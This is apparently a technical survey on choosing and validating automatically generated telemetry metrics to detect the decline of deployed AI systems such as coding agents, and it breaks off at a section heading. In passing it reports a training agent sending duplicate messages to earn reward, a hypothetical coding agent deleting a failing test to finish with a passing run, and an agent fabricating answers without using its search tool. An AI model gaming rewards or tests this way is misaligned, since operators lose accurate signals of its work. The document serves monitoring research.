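# Choosing and validating automatically generated metrics to detect the decline of deployed AI systems

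## What deterioration is and what telemetry records

A deployed AI system deteriorates when it becomes worse at its task, whether the cause is a change in the model, the surrounding software, the servers or the requests people send. Deterioration usually produces no error message. A chatbot can give worse advice than it did last month and still respond just as quickly. Operators therefore look for deterioration in telemetry, the records a system produces in use, such as requests, tool calls, timings, user corrections and counts of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A program can turn these records into hundreds of candidate metrics, numbers that might track quality but have not yet been shown to do so. Most are useless, and with so many candidates, some useless ones will look excellent by chance. Choosing the few that work, and checking them before anyone relies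 on them, is largely a statistical problem. Much of the recent work on it concerns language models and coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code for a developer.

### An exact definition

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give each answer a loss, a number from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong). They write $R_0$ for the expected loss under conditions in which the operator knows the system does well, and $R_t$ for the expected loss at time step $t$ after deployment. The running risk is the average so far:

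$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} R_{t'}$$

A harmful decline has occurred once $\bar{R}_t > R_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the extra loss the operator will accept. If answers are either right or wrong, $\bar{R}_t$ and $R_0$ are error rates. For example, if $R_0$ is 10% and the operator will accept an error rate of up to 12%, $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is 2 percentage points.

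Averaging from the first day delays detection. If the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, the running average passes 12% only after another 25 days, even when the operator knows the true error rate for every day. Comparing only the most recent week with $R_0$ would reveal the jump sooner, but each comparison would use less data.

Zhang and colleagues also hold the model fixed and let only the data change, which covers both the inputs and the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, also fix the model, and aim to flag a change in inputs only when the model underperforms on them. A fixed model is too narrow an assumption for a coding agent, because the vendor can swap the model, edit its instructions or move it to other servers while developers' requests stay the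 same. The inequality still applies, because it compares error rates regardless of why one of them rose.

### Drift, changed behaviour and outages

Drift can make a model worse, but it doesn't have to. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, defines data drift as a shift of the inputs away from the training data, and concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. The usual drift tests compare input distributions one variable at a time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that these tests are independent of the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm when nothing has got worse.

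In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), researchers trained a fraud classifier on one period and scored it on each later window. The input features shifted, and the share of fraud shifted moderately, but the classifier's performance did not drop significantly in the statistical sense. Because this does not show that no drop occurred, the researchers also trained a second classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. Giving it the fraud labels did not help, which suggests that the link between features and fraud had held. Performance can even improve under drift. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, accuracy rose by 9.5 points when the researchers moved from the men in a 1994 census dataset to the women.

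A change in behaviour is also not necessarily a decline. A coding agent that starts reading twice as many files before each edit may have become more careful or less competent, and we can't tell which from the file count alone. A system can also deteriorate while a metric stays steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case from a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of the outputs fell 6.5-fold. That would be harmless in a tool that sorts invoices, but it would be deterioration in one that suggests product names, where accuracy would be the wrong loss to measure. The definition of deterioration therefore depends on choosing a loss that suits the task.

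Ordinary service monitoring tracks latency, availability, throughput and error rates. It catches outages well, because requests fail or time out. But Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, note that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its relevance or accuracy falls. AgentEnsemble's *Behavioral Metrics* (2026), a design proposal for a Java agent framework, gives a hypothetical example in which the dashboard looks better while the agent gets worse. After a model upgrade, a research agent stops calling its search tool and makes up answers from memory. Latency falls because there are no network trips, token counts fall because no retrieved text enters the prompt, and the error rate stays at zero.

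Real incidents look much the same. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant agent, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. In one failure, a logging bug saved an error page into a cache, and a language model downstream turned it into a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which went to the user as a routine digest. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu counted only incidents that had a silent phase, so the passing checks partly reflect how the sample was chosen, and the study covers one system with one human operator. The length of the silent phases is still informative. Large providers are exposed too. In 2025, server bugs at Anthropic degraded some of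 Claude's answers.

### What telemetry holds

The running example is an invented coding agent. A developer asks it to fix a date parser that mishandles leap years. The agent reads six files, edits two, runs the tests three times and uses 41,000 tokens. The developer interrupts once to say it is working in the wrong module. The log records file reads, edits, test runs, tokens and interruptions, each with a time and a session number, but not whether the fix was right.

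Real logs contain more detail but also lack a direct measure of quality. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes metrics exported as time series, events exported as logs and, optionally, traces, which link the steps of a single request. For agents built with its software kit, Anthropic records a span (a timed entry) for every model request and tool run, and log events for prompts and tool results. An older copy of the documentation, Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, lists seven metrics: sessions started, lines of code modified, pull requests, commits, cost, tokens, and decisions on whether the agent may make an edit. Only the permission decisions come close to measuring quality, and a developer can approve a bad edit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a vendor-neutral standard still in development, aims to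 give such records common names across products.

AgentEnsemble proposes logging the tools a model requests separately from the tools that run. If requests rise while runs stay flat, the model is repeatedly requesting tools that are missing or that a permission rule blocks, and a log of only completed runs would not show this. It also proposes logging the number of reasoning steps per task, repeated calls with the same arguments, and how often the software has to prompt the model to repair badly formatted output.

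### Labels and proxies

A label is a trusted judgement of whether one output was good, from a person, a test or a later outcome. For the leap-year fix, the label might come from a colleague who reviews the code, a test suite that the agent did not write, or a month in which nobody reverts the change. Review takes a colleague's time, the test suite may not cover leap years, and the last label takes a month to arrive.

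The label for a prediction, meaning the true outcome, can arrive late or never. One model that Nguyen and colleagues study predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so the label can take two weeks to arrive. Acting on a prediction can also remove its label, because if doctors intervene and the patient lives, nobody learns whether the model was right. Naveed and colleagues list labels removed by corrective action alongside labels that come late or not at all, and 15 of their 94 sources report the problem.

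Operators therefore use proxies, easily computed measures that stand in for labels. Drift scores are a common choice, though *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they correlate only weakly with loss of performance. Nguyen and colleagues measure disagreement instead. They sample many plausible variants of a classifier and record how much the most divergent variant disagrees with the original on familiar data. They flag the classifier when disagreement on new data exceeds a high percentile of the recorded values. This method needs no labels, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs have changed, and it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted coding agents do not have.

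Another proxy is a second language model acting as judge. Judges make systematic mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues correct for them with a small labelled sample. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of the coding agent's sessions and fails 8% of them. Engineers check 200 other sessions by hand and find 13% bad, where the judge had failed only 9% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is

$$8\% + (13\% - 9\%) = 12\%.$$

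The full method adds a weight that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The estimate is correct on average, however poor the judge is, as long as the 200 sessions are sampled at random from the same traffic. Choosing sessions because a user complained would bias the estimate.

### Baseline, p-value, confidence interval, effect size

A baseline period is the stretch of time an operator treats as normal and compares later values against. It has to come from the system being monitored. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) calibrated a failure monitor on one open model and ran it on another, with matched tasks and tools. The monitor's AUROC, the chance that it scores a failing run as more suspicious than a healthy one, was 0.527, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. After recalibration on the model it was monitoring, its AUROC was 0.885. The baseline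 also has to be healthy, because later comparisons will treat any fault already present in it as normal.

Suppose developers interrupted the coding agent in 200 of 2,000 baseline sessions (10%) and in 240 of the latest 2,000 (12%). The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, is about 0.04. People often misread it as the probability that nothing changed. By a common convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. An operator who tests hundreds of metrics at that level will get many false findings, and needs additional statistical methods to control the false discovery rate, the share of findings that are false.

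A confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions, a stated share of such ranges contain the true value. The 95% interval for the rise in interruptions runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. An operator can see from this interval, but not from the p-value alone, that the data fit both a trivial rise and a serious one. The p-value and the interval both treat sessions as independent, so one irritated developer with forty interrupted sessions would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

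Effect size is the size of the change, here 2 points. With 200,000 sessions in each period, a rise from 10% to 10.2% would also give a p-value near 0.04, but few people would want an alarm for it. *When to Trust a PFN* labels a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 points, because at 1,280 samples a larger drop is distinguishable from sampling noise at 95% confidence. That limit depends on the sample size, not on harm. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so four times the data would halve it to 2.4 points, and a 3-point drop would change from benign to harmful even though its effect on users was the same. The tolerance in Zhang and colleagues' inequality avoids this problem because the operator sets it according to how large a change matters.

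### From log to alarm

Getting from the coding agent's raw log to an alarm takes five steps.

1. Generate. A program computes many candidate metrics from the log: file reads per edit, the share of test runs that fail, tokens per finished task, interruptions per session, and several hundred more.
2. Select. Someone, or some algorithm, throws out near-duplicates and numbers nobody can interpret.
3. Test. The operator checks whether the remaining metrics differ between periods, or between good and bad sessions, by more than chance would produce given how many were tried.
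4. Validate. The operator tries the survivors on data that played no part in choosing them. An A/A test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system, should show nothing beyond chance. A seeded fault, a defect introduced on purpose, should produce a reaction.
5. Watch. What remains is a monitoring signal, a metric that somebody follows in order to act on it, with a rule for when to raise the alarm.

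Validation is easy to skip because an unvalidated signal looks just like a working one. Wu found 67 automated checks that had passed every time for months while executing empty strings.

### What the literature reviews found

The two reviews by Naveed and colleagues are the broadest surveys of current practice, but they count what publications describe, which is only a rough guide to what companies do. In the 2025 review, which did not cover large language models, the main techniques for detecting data drift were statistical tests and distance measures between old and new data. Nearly half of the studies needed no labels, and only about 13% evaluated anything in an industrial setting. The 2026 review does cover large language models. Its leading detection techniques are fixed thresholds, distance measures, hand-written rules and language models acting as judges, though formal statistical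 tests also appear. Checks on slices (subsets of the traffic, such as one task type) get less attention. A fixed threshold has no built-in false-alarm probability, so its quality depends on whoever chose it, and 15 sources report problems with thresholds and alert quality.

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages and record how far software has taken over each.

| Stage | What happens | Automation |
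|---|---|---|
| Define | Choosing metrics, data rules, baselines and thresholds | Metrics and rules mostly manual; baselines and thresholds often partly automated |
| Observe | Collecting logs and traces | Mainly partly automated; interception of requests and responses fully automated |
| Detect | Comparing, testing, judging | Mostly automatic |
| Notify | Alerts, reports, dashboards | Alerts fully automated; reports partly; dashboards mostly manual |
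| Analyze | Finding the cause | Largely manual or partly automated |
| Respond | Blocking outputs, retraining | Blocking fully automated; retraining fully or partly |

Generating and selecting metrics both belong to the Define stage, where people still do most of the work. Validation has no stage of its own. The reviewers list proxy reliability and systematic testing of monitors among the open problems and recommend deliberate fault injection as future work.

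There is little evidence that these monitoring approaches work in live use. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. There is even less evidence for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are the websites of monitoring tools.

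## How candidate metrics are generated

Software can generate candidate metrics by combining logged quantities mechanically, by having a language model read transcripts, or by training a small neural network to find recurring patterns in text.

### Templates

A template has three blanks: a base quantity from the log, a statistic that summarises it, and a slice of the traffic. For the coding agent, 20 base quantities might include file reads, edits, failed test runs, tokens, minutes and interruptions, each counted per session. The four statistics could be the mean, the median, the 95th percentile and the share of sessions where the value is zero. The six slices could be all sessions together and five task types, such as bug fixes and documentation. A program that fills in every combination produces

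$$20 \times 4 \times 6 = 480$$

candidates. One of them is the 95th percentile of tokens in bug-fix sessions.

If the program also divides one quantity by another (file reads per edit, say), twenty quantities form 190 pairs, which add 190 × 4 × 6 = 4,560 ratios. FRESH, an older method for time series, enumerates features in a similar way. The data these metrics need is usually already in the log. For example, an OpenAI cookbook (a worked code example) on evaluating agent traces in bulk uses a data format with fields for loops and retries, which could serve as base quantities, and for agent version and market conditions, which could serve as slices.

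Templates are good at catching failures that change how much of something the agent does. For the research agent that stopped calling its search tool, the share of sessions with zero searches would jump, and nobody would need to suspect the search tool beforehand. Templates can't catch a failure that exists only in the content of the agent's work, such as a wrong leap-year fix that passes the agent's own tests, because the counts look normal.

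Templates also introduce some errors. The 480 candidates provide far fewer than 480 independent pieces of evidence, because cost rises with tokens and tokens rise with minutes. Some candidates rest on very little data. If documentation makes up 3% of 2,000 weekly sessions, that slice has 60 sessions, and its 95th percentile depends on about three of them. Templates also don't specify whether a rise is good or bad, so a person has to decide afterwards.

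A fixed template also misses failures that need several conditions at once, such as long sessions on one task type with one tool switched off. An agent can search the table for these failures instead of enumerating every combination. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested this on 15 synthetic tables, each with 53 to 65 variables and one million to ten million rows, that together contained 351 planted mechanisms. Its agent, HypAgent, proposes hypotheses from a sample of rows, refines the promising ones on the full table, and then subtracts the variation it has explained so that it doesn't keep rediscovering the strongest effect. The accepted hypotheses are specific, for example that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises a customer's chance of leaving by six percentage points.

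The researchers checked each proposal by intervening on the hidden model that had generated the data, and by default they required the claimed size to be within 10% of the true one. Just under half of HypAgent's proposals passed (precision 0.47), and it recovered about half of the planted mechanisms (recall 0.51). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the strongest competing method. In most failures, the agent found a relevant variable but got the threshold, condition or size wrong.

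This standard is stricter than monitoring requires, because a monitoring signal only has to correlate with quality, not cause it. Some proposals that failed the test might still be usable signals as long as the correlation holds. HypAgent also needs an outcome to explain, which for a coding agent means labels or a proxy for them.

### Language models that read transcripts

Many failures in a coding session are visible only in the text, where a language model can look for them. OpenAI's cookbook, written with the consultancy Slalom, describes a full pipeline. It evaluates a team of agents that handles electric car orders for a simulated business.

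1. Collect traces. The simulation ran 1,000 orders, and 992 left a complete record of events, tool calls and handoffs between agents.
2. Grade each trace. An evaluation tool called Promptfoo scored every run on five questions: whether the evidence supported the final decision, whether the agents followed policy, whether the right specialists took part, whether they noticed changes in the market, and whether human review was proportionate to the risk.
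3. Write a trace document. A program condenses each run into a short text with the type of order, the handoffs, the problems found and the outcome.
4. Cluster. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. One algorithm (UMAP) reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions, and another (HDBSCAN) finds dense groups and leaves the stragglers out as noise.
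5. Name the clusters. A term scores highly for a cluster when it is frequent there and rare elsewhere: $\text{score}(t,k) = tf(t,k) \times \log\frac{1+N}{1+df(t)}$, where $tf$ counts the term $t$ in cluster $k$, $df$ counts how many clusters or documents contain it, and $N$ is the size of the comparison population.
6. Rank. An impact score multiplies how common a pattern is by a version of the same figure weighted for severity. A second number, lift, divides the pattern's share within a slice by its share overall.

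The patterns that emerged included rerouted deliveries, drifting prices and mismatches between wheels and trim. Each can become a candidate metric if the operator tracks how often it occurs. The cookbook recommends tracking patterns by model version and prompt version.

The pipeline clusters only flagged traces, which are runs that failed a grade, ended badly or raised a problem along the way. It leaves out any run that finishes normally and passes all five questions, so it can organise failures that the graders or the software already partly detect but can't discover one that they all miss. The pipeline also drops the eight orders without a complete record, and in a live system the missing records could well be the crashes.

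Clustering only flagged traces also distorts lift. Suppose the old version of the coding agent has 200 flagged sessions in 1,000, and the new version has 100 in 1,000. In each version, the agent edits the wrong module in 10 of the flagged sessions. This pattern's share of flagged sessions is 5% for the old version, 10% for the new one and 6.7% overall, so its lift on the new version is 1.5. An operator reading the lift table would investigate a regression, although the pattern occurs in 1% of all sessions in both versions and other flagged sessions have become less common. Calculating the pattern's share of all sessions avoids this.

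People wrote the five questions and the cluster names come from word counts, so the models do less here than one might expect. By contrast, in Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, language models both read the game records and write the hypotheses. The researchers studied an agent learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and betray one another. They studied it during training, not deployment, but asked how its behaviour changed over time, which an operator also wants to know. One model compressed each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then compressed each batch of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000. A stronger model read 50 of these batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

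Such a hypothesis becomes a metric when a model marks every session yes or no and the operator tracks the share marked yes. SPADE and AutoMetrics also write the checks or grading criteria themselves.

A model that reads whole transcripts can find failures that unfold over many steps. One of the 14 hypotheses was that the agent proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, and counting messages would not reveal this. But a batch summary keeps about one token in 180, so it may leave out a fault that appears in only a few games, and the last model would never receive it. Small numerical shifts are also hard to detect this way, because a drop from six file reads per edit to five looks normal in any single session.

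The correlations a language model reports can change with the order in which it reads the texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, hid 10 texts with odd pairings of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones and asked a language model for unexpected correlations. Over ten reshufflings of the same texts, the model found the planted pairings only some of the time, even with its sampling randomness set to zero. An operator who uses a model this way once a week could mistake this instability for a change in the agent.

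### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a text's vector as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Training on the vectors alone, with no labels, tends to produce features that match ideas a person would recognise. With $e$ for the text's vector, the network computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

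TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{e}$ is close to $e$. Because only $k$ features can be active at once, each has to represent a recurring pattern.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) builds on this with a method called HypotheSAEs. The method trains the autoencoder on the texts under study, then uses a lasso (a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero) to pick the features that best predict a target, such as a restaurant's star rating. For each chosen feature, it shows a language model ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and asks for a description of what separates them. It does this three times and keeps the description that best matches the feature's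 activations on 200 further examples.

The number of features determines how fine the autoencoder's distinctions are. For example, the researchers suggest that with 16 features it might learn one for reviews that mention price, while with 32 it might learn separate features for high and low prices. For restaurant reviews, they used 1,024 features with 32 active.

The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on three synthetic tasks with known answers and three real datasets: pairs of headlines that a website had shown to readers at random, restaurant reviews, and speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per real dataset, and the researchers counted how many still predicted the target on held-out texts when all 20 were included in one regression. For HypotheSAEs, 45 of 60 did, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three competing methods.

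It also cost only $1.29 on the speeches, compared with $69.92 and $11.02 for two methods that have a language model annotate the training texts. A topic model that clusters texts cost $0.19.

One of those competitors did slightly better at predicting restaurant ratings overall, with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". Movva and colleagues object that this merely restates the rating, which is a fair complaint for a scientist. The equivalent for an operator, "the developer sounds dissatisfied", might still be useful because it is available for sessions that nobody has reviewed, though it wouldn't help to find the cause.

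The name of a feature matters because the operator will track the name, not the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much the naming step can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature $Z$ is active and texts where it isn't, and let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for texts that do or don't fit the name. Then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

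where recall and precision measure how well the name and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose 40% of coding sessions that activate a feature are bad, against 10% of the others, so $S(Z) = 0.30$. If the feature and its name each apply to 5% of sessions and both recall and precision are 0.9, then $\delta = 0.1/0.95 \approx 0.105$, and the named metric separates good from bad by at least 0.195. If they are only 0.6, $\delta$ is 0.42 and the bound guarantees nothing.

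Names for the same feature vary widely in quality. For 20 features from the restaurant reviews, the researchers generated ten names each and used F1 to score how well each name matched its feature. Across features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst. One feature's best name, about billing disputes, explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Its worst, about management responding to a complaint, explained 0.3%, so an operator given only that name would have discarded a good feature.

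HypotheSAEs needs a target, but live systems have few labels, so a common workaround is to use time as the target and look for features that became more or less frequent. Jiang and colleagues do this with an existing autoencoder of 65,536 features, run on a separate "reader" model, so they need no access to the model that wrote the texts. They compared answers to 1,000 chat prompts from five OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that later models discussed trade-offs more and that models from GPT-4.1 on offered personalised follow-ups. Because the target is time, the method also finds changes that did not reduce quality.

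Learned features suit failures of style and form. In a search for texts where a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary text search returned a document about loops, whereas Jiang and colleagues' features returned one that contained such a loop. Using the features to find differences between sets of model answers cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model compare them. But the method could analyse only texts under 2,048 tokens, and most coding sessions are longer. A feature can also fail to activate on cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead, a fault known as absorption. And an autoencoder has features only for patterns it learned in training, so a general one may have none for a problem peculiar to one company's code.

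Yan and colleagues applied both autoencoder features and their summarising pipeline to the same games. They also used a model to group features with similar explanations. Three experts rated the hypotheses. Three language models then guessed the order of two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, with and without each hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as useful if it significantly improved the models' accuracy.

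| Source of hypotheses | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Share that improved the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the summariser's hypotheses best, but these did worst in the test. The table probably understates what the summariser can do, because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which puts hypotheses about strategy over a whole game at a disadvantage. Learned features also produced some poor hypotheses. When 32 volunteers tried the same guessing task, one about foreign-language diplomacy lowered their accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no example of it.

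In the same study, one training run improved and another stalled. Their rewards separated at step 9, but a feature that tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game separated them at step 6, which suggests that such features might give early warning. Tool calls are in the log, however, so a template counting successful calls to that tool might well have shown the same thing with very little work. The researchers also picked this feature out afterwards, from a single pair of runs.

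Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. By that reasoning, once a feature has revealed a problem, an operator should write a direct check for it. Yan and colleagues did something like this. A feature showed that their agent was sending duplicate messages, which earned it reward, and they then noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which did not. They confirmed both behaviors with keyword matching.

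Other successors change how features are selected. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by their relation to a classifier's errors. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes features from an autoencoder trained on an outside corpus and applies formal statistical tests to them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) addresses features that stand out because of a confounding variable. For example, talk of national parks predicts a politician's party because some states have more public land than others, not because parks are a partisan issue.

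Their main remedy subtracts each subgroup's average from both the features and the target before running the lasso, and gives rare subgroups more weight. In synthetic tests where the subgroup of interest was rarest, the plain lasso had an F1 of 0.23, the same as choosing features at random, and the corrected lasso had 0.53. The correction fails when a difference reverses direction between subgroups. In that case, only a second method, which lets each feature's effect differ by subgroup, recovered the planted answers. Both methods require someone to name the subgroups in advance.

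### A retry count that counted something else

Some errors occur before any of these methods starts. Retries seem like an ideal base quantity because a developer who asks for the same thing twice was probably unhappy with the first attempt. Many dashboards, including an early version of the one described in ai-agents-metrics' *100% of Claude “retries” are subagent spawns, not user retries* (2026), estimate retries by counting the Claude Code session files in a thread and subtracting one. One developer's history over about six months had 262 files in 88 threads, which gives 174 retries, or about two per thread.

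No thread actually had more than one main session. Claude Code writes a separate file whenever it hands part of a job to a sub-agent, and all 174 extra files came from sub-agents.

The templates turn this one quantity into 24 of the 480 candidates, all with a misleading name. Statistical selection might well keep them, because the "retry count" could predict bad sessions quite well. Agents presumably delegate more on large jobs, which presumably fail more often. If a new release delegated more, perhaps with good results, the dashboard would show more retries, as if developers were losing patience. The count would also make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, look better by comparison. The same developer's 72 Codex threads had one session each, but Codex had no sub-agents to count.

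A language model given the raw files might detect that an agent, not a person, wrote the opening request. It could not detect this from a trace document that contained only extracted values such as "retries: 3". A learned feature could pick up the style of agent-written requests, but the model that names the feature is given only sample texts and might well label it "gives detailed instructions".

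The project fixed this by not counting a file as a main session if its name starts with "agent-" or it sits in a sub-agents folder. To check the rule, the project matched every sub-agent call in one thread's log to a file created within three milliseconds. The check is worth repeating after an upgrade, since another version of the software might store its files differently. With the rule in place, the retry count is zero in every thread, so it can't signal anything. It also misses developers who repeat themselves within a session. The number of sub-agents per thread does vary, and it is still a good candidate metric under its own name.

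## Reducing many candidates to a few interpretable signals

The templates described above produce 480 candidate metrics for the coding agent, too many for anyone to follow. An algorithm can shorten the list, but the operator first has to choose a selection target, which defines what a metric must do to stay on the list. Changing the target can affect which metrics remain more than changing the algorithm does.

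### Three selection targets

An operator can select metrics using one of three targets. If the target is labelled quality, the operator keeps the metrics that best predict which sessions were bad. If the target is time, the operator keeps those that best separate sessions before a date, such as a release, from sessions after it. If the target is coverage, the operator keeps a set of metrics that together catch the known failures.

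Suppose engineers have labelled 200 of the coding agent's sessions and found 40 of them bad. A new release came out halfway through the period.

| Candidate metric | Bad sessions (of 40) | Good sessions (of 160) | All sessions before release | All sessions after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with no passing test after the last edit | 28 | 32 | 30% | 30% |
| Fails the same test three times in a row | 20 | 16 | 18% | 18% |
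| Deletes a test | 4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Hands work to a sub-agent | 12 | 48 | 10% | 50% |

Which metrics an operator keeps depends on the goal. For the two best predictors of a bad session, the operator keeps untested endings and repeated test failures. To compare the two periods, the operator keeps sub-agent use, although it is equally common in good and bad sessions. For coverage, the operator keeps untested endings and deleted tests. Suppose all 20 bad sessions with repeated test failures also ended untested. Repeated failures would then identify no bad sessions that untested endings miss. Deleted tests would identify four more, because an agent that deletes a failing test can finish with a passing run.

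Using time as the target requires no labels, but a metric can predict the time period by picking up almost any change, not only a decline in quality. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), researchers could identify which coding agent had produced a trace about 90% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing, because agents differ in how they go about a problem. If a vendor swaps the model, many metrics will probably differ between the two periods whether the new model is better or worse. The time target is more useful when the operator already knows from another source that quality fell on a particular date and wants to find out what else changed.

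Choosing metrics by how well they predict labelled quality requires labels, and the chosen metrics may reflect the difficulty of the work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, cites research in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. This may well be because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. If so, run length would rise when developers brought harder tasks, even if the agent had not declined. *Inside the Scaffold* also notes that one comparison of agents used a different model in each, so it cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software.

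Coverage needs labelled examples of each failure, so it can't reward a metric for catching a failure that nobody has seen yet.

### Ranking and pruning

The simplest algorithm scores each candidate on its own. If $x_{ij}$ is the value of metric $j$ in session $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a bad session and 0 for a good one, the correlation is

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

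and the operator keeps the metrics with the largest $|r_j|$. For the time target, $y_i$ is 1 for sessions after the release. The largest of 480 correlations will look better than it deserves, which is the subject of the next section.

Ranking also keeps near-duplicates. Suppose tokens have a correlation of 0.50 with bad sessions, minutes 0.48 and syntax errors (edits that leave the code unreadable to the computer) 0.30. Tokens and minutes have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and neither is correlated with syntax errors. Keeping the top two would select tokens and minutes. Tokens alone explain $0.50^2 = 25\%$ of the variation in the labels, and adding minutes still gives 25%. Tokens and syntax errors together explain $0.50^2 + 0.30^2 = 34\%$.

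A simple remedy is to go down the ranking and drop any metric whose correlation with one already kept exceeds, say, 0.8. Another is to group correlated metrics into clusters and keep only the member of each cluster that best predicts the label. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) shows that a suitably weighted average of the cluster can predict better than any one member, because the members' errors partly cancel. But an average of tokens and minutes has no unit that a person on call would recognise. Since the members of a cluster predict almost equally well, keeping the one that is easiest to explain often makes sense.

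### The lasso

The lasso, which HypotheSAEs uses to pick its features, considers all the metrics at once. It chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_k x_{ik}\beta_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the quantity being minimised for each unit of a coefficient's size. In the example, all variables are centred and scaled to length 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, so a metric gets a non-zero coefficient only if its correlation with what the other metrics leave unexplained exceeds $\lambda/2 = 0.2$.

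1. Tokens get $0.50 - 0.2 = 0.3$.
2. Minutes have a remaining correlation of $0.48 - 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.195$, just under 0.2, so they get zero.
3. Syntax errors overlap with neither, so they get $0.30 - 0.2 = 0.1$.

The lasso therefore keeps the useful pair. But it chose tokens over minutes because of a gap of 0.02 between their correlations with the label, and another 200 labelled sessions could easily reverse that choice. Faletto and Bien prove, for a simple case with two equally good proxies for the same hidden quantity, that the lasso tends to pick either one with equal probability. An operator who reruns the selection every quarter could find that a chart of minutes has replaced the chart of tokens even though the agent has not changed.

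### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) combines the metrics into one score instead of choosing between them. With a single component, it finds the weights $w$ of length 1 that maximise the squared covariance between the combined score and the labels:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \text{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

Here $X$ is the table of metric values, with each metric rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The solution is proportional to $X^\top y$, so each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the labels. In the example, the weights are 0.66 for tokens, 0.64 for minutes and 0.40 for syntax errors.

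This works well for prediction when there are many overlapping metrics and few labels, because it doesn't require choosing between near-duplicates. It is less useful for selection, because keeping the metrics with the largest weights gives the same list as ranking each metric on its own, so tokens and minutes rank highest again.

### Stability selection

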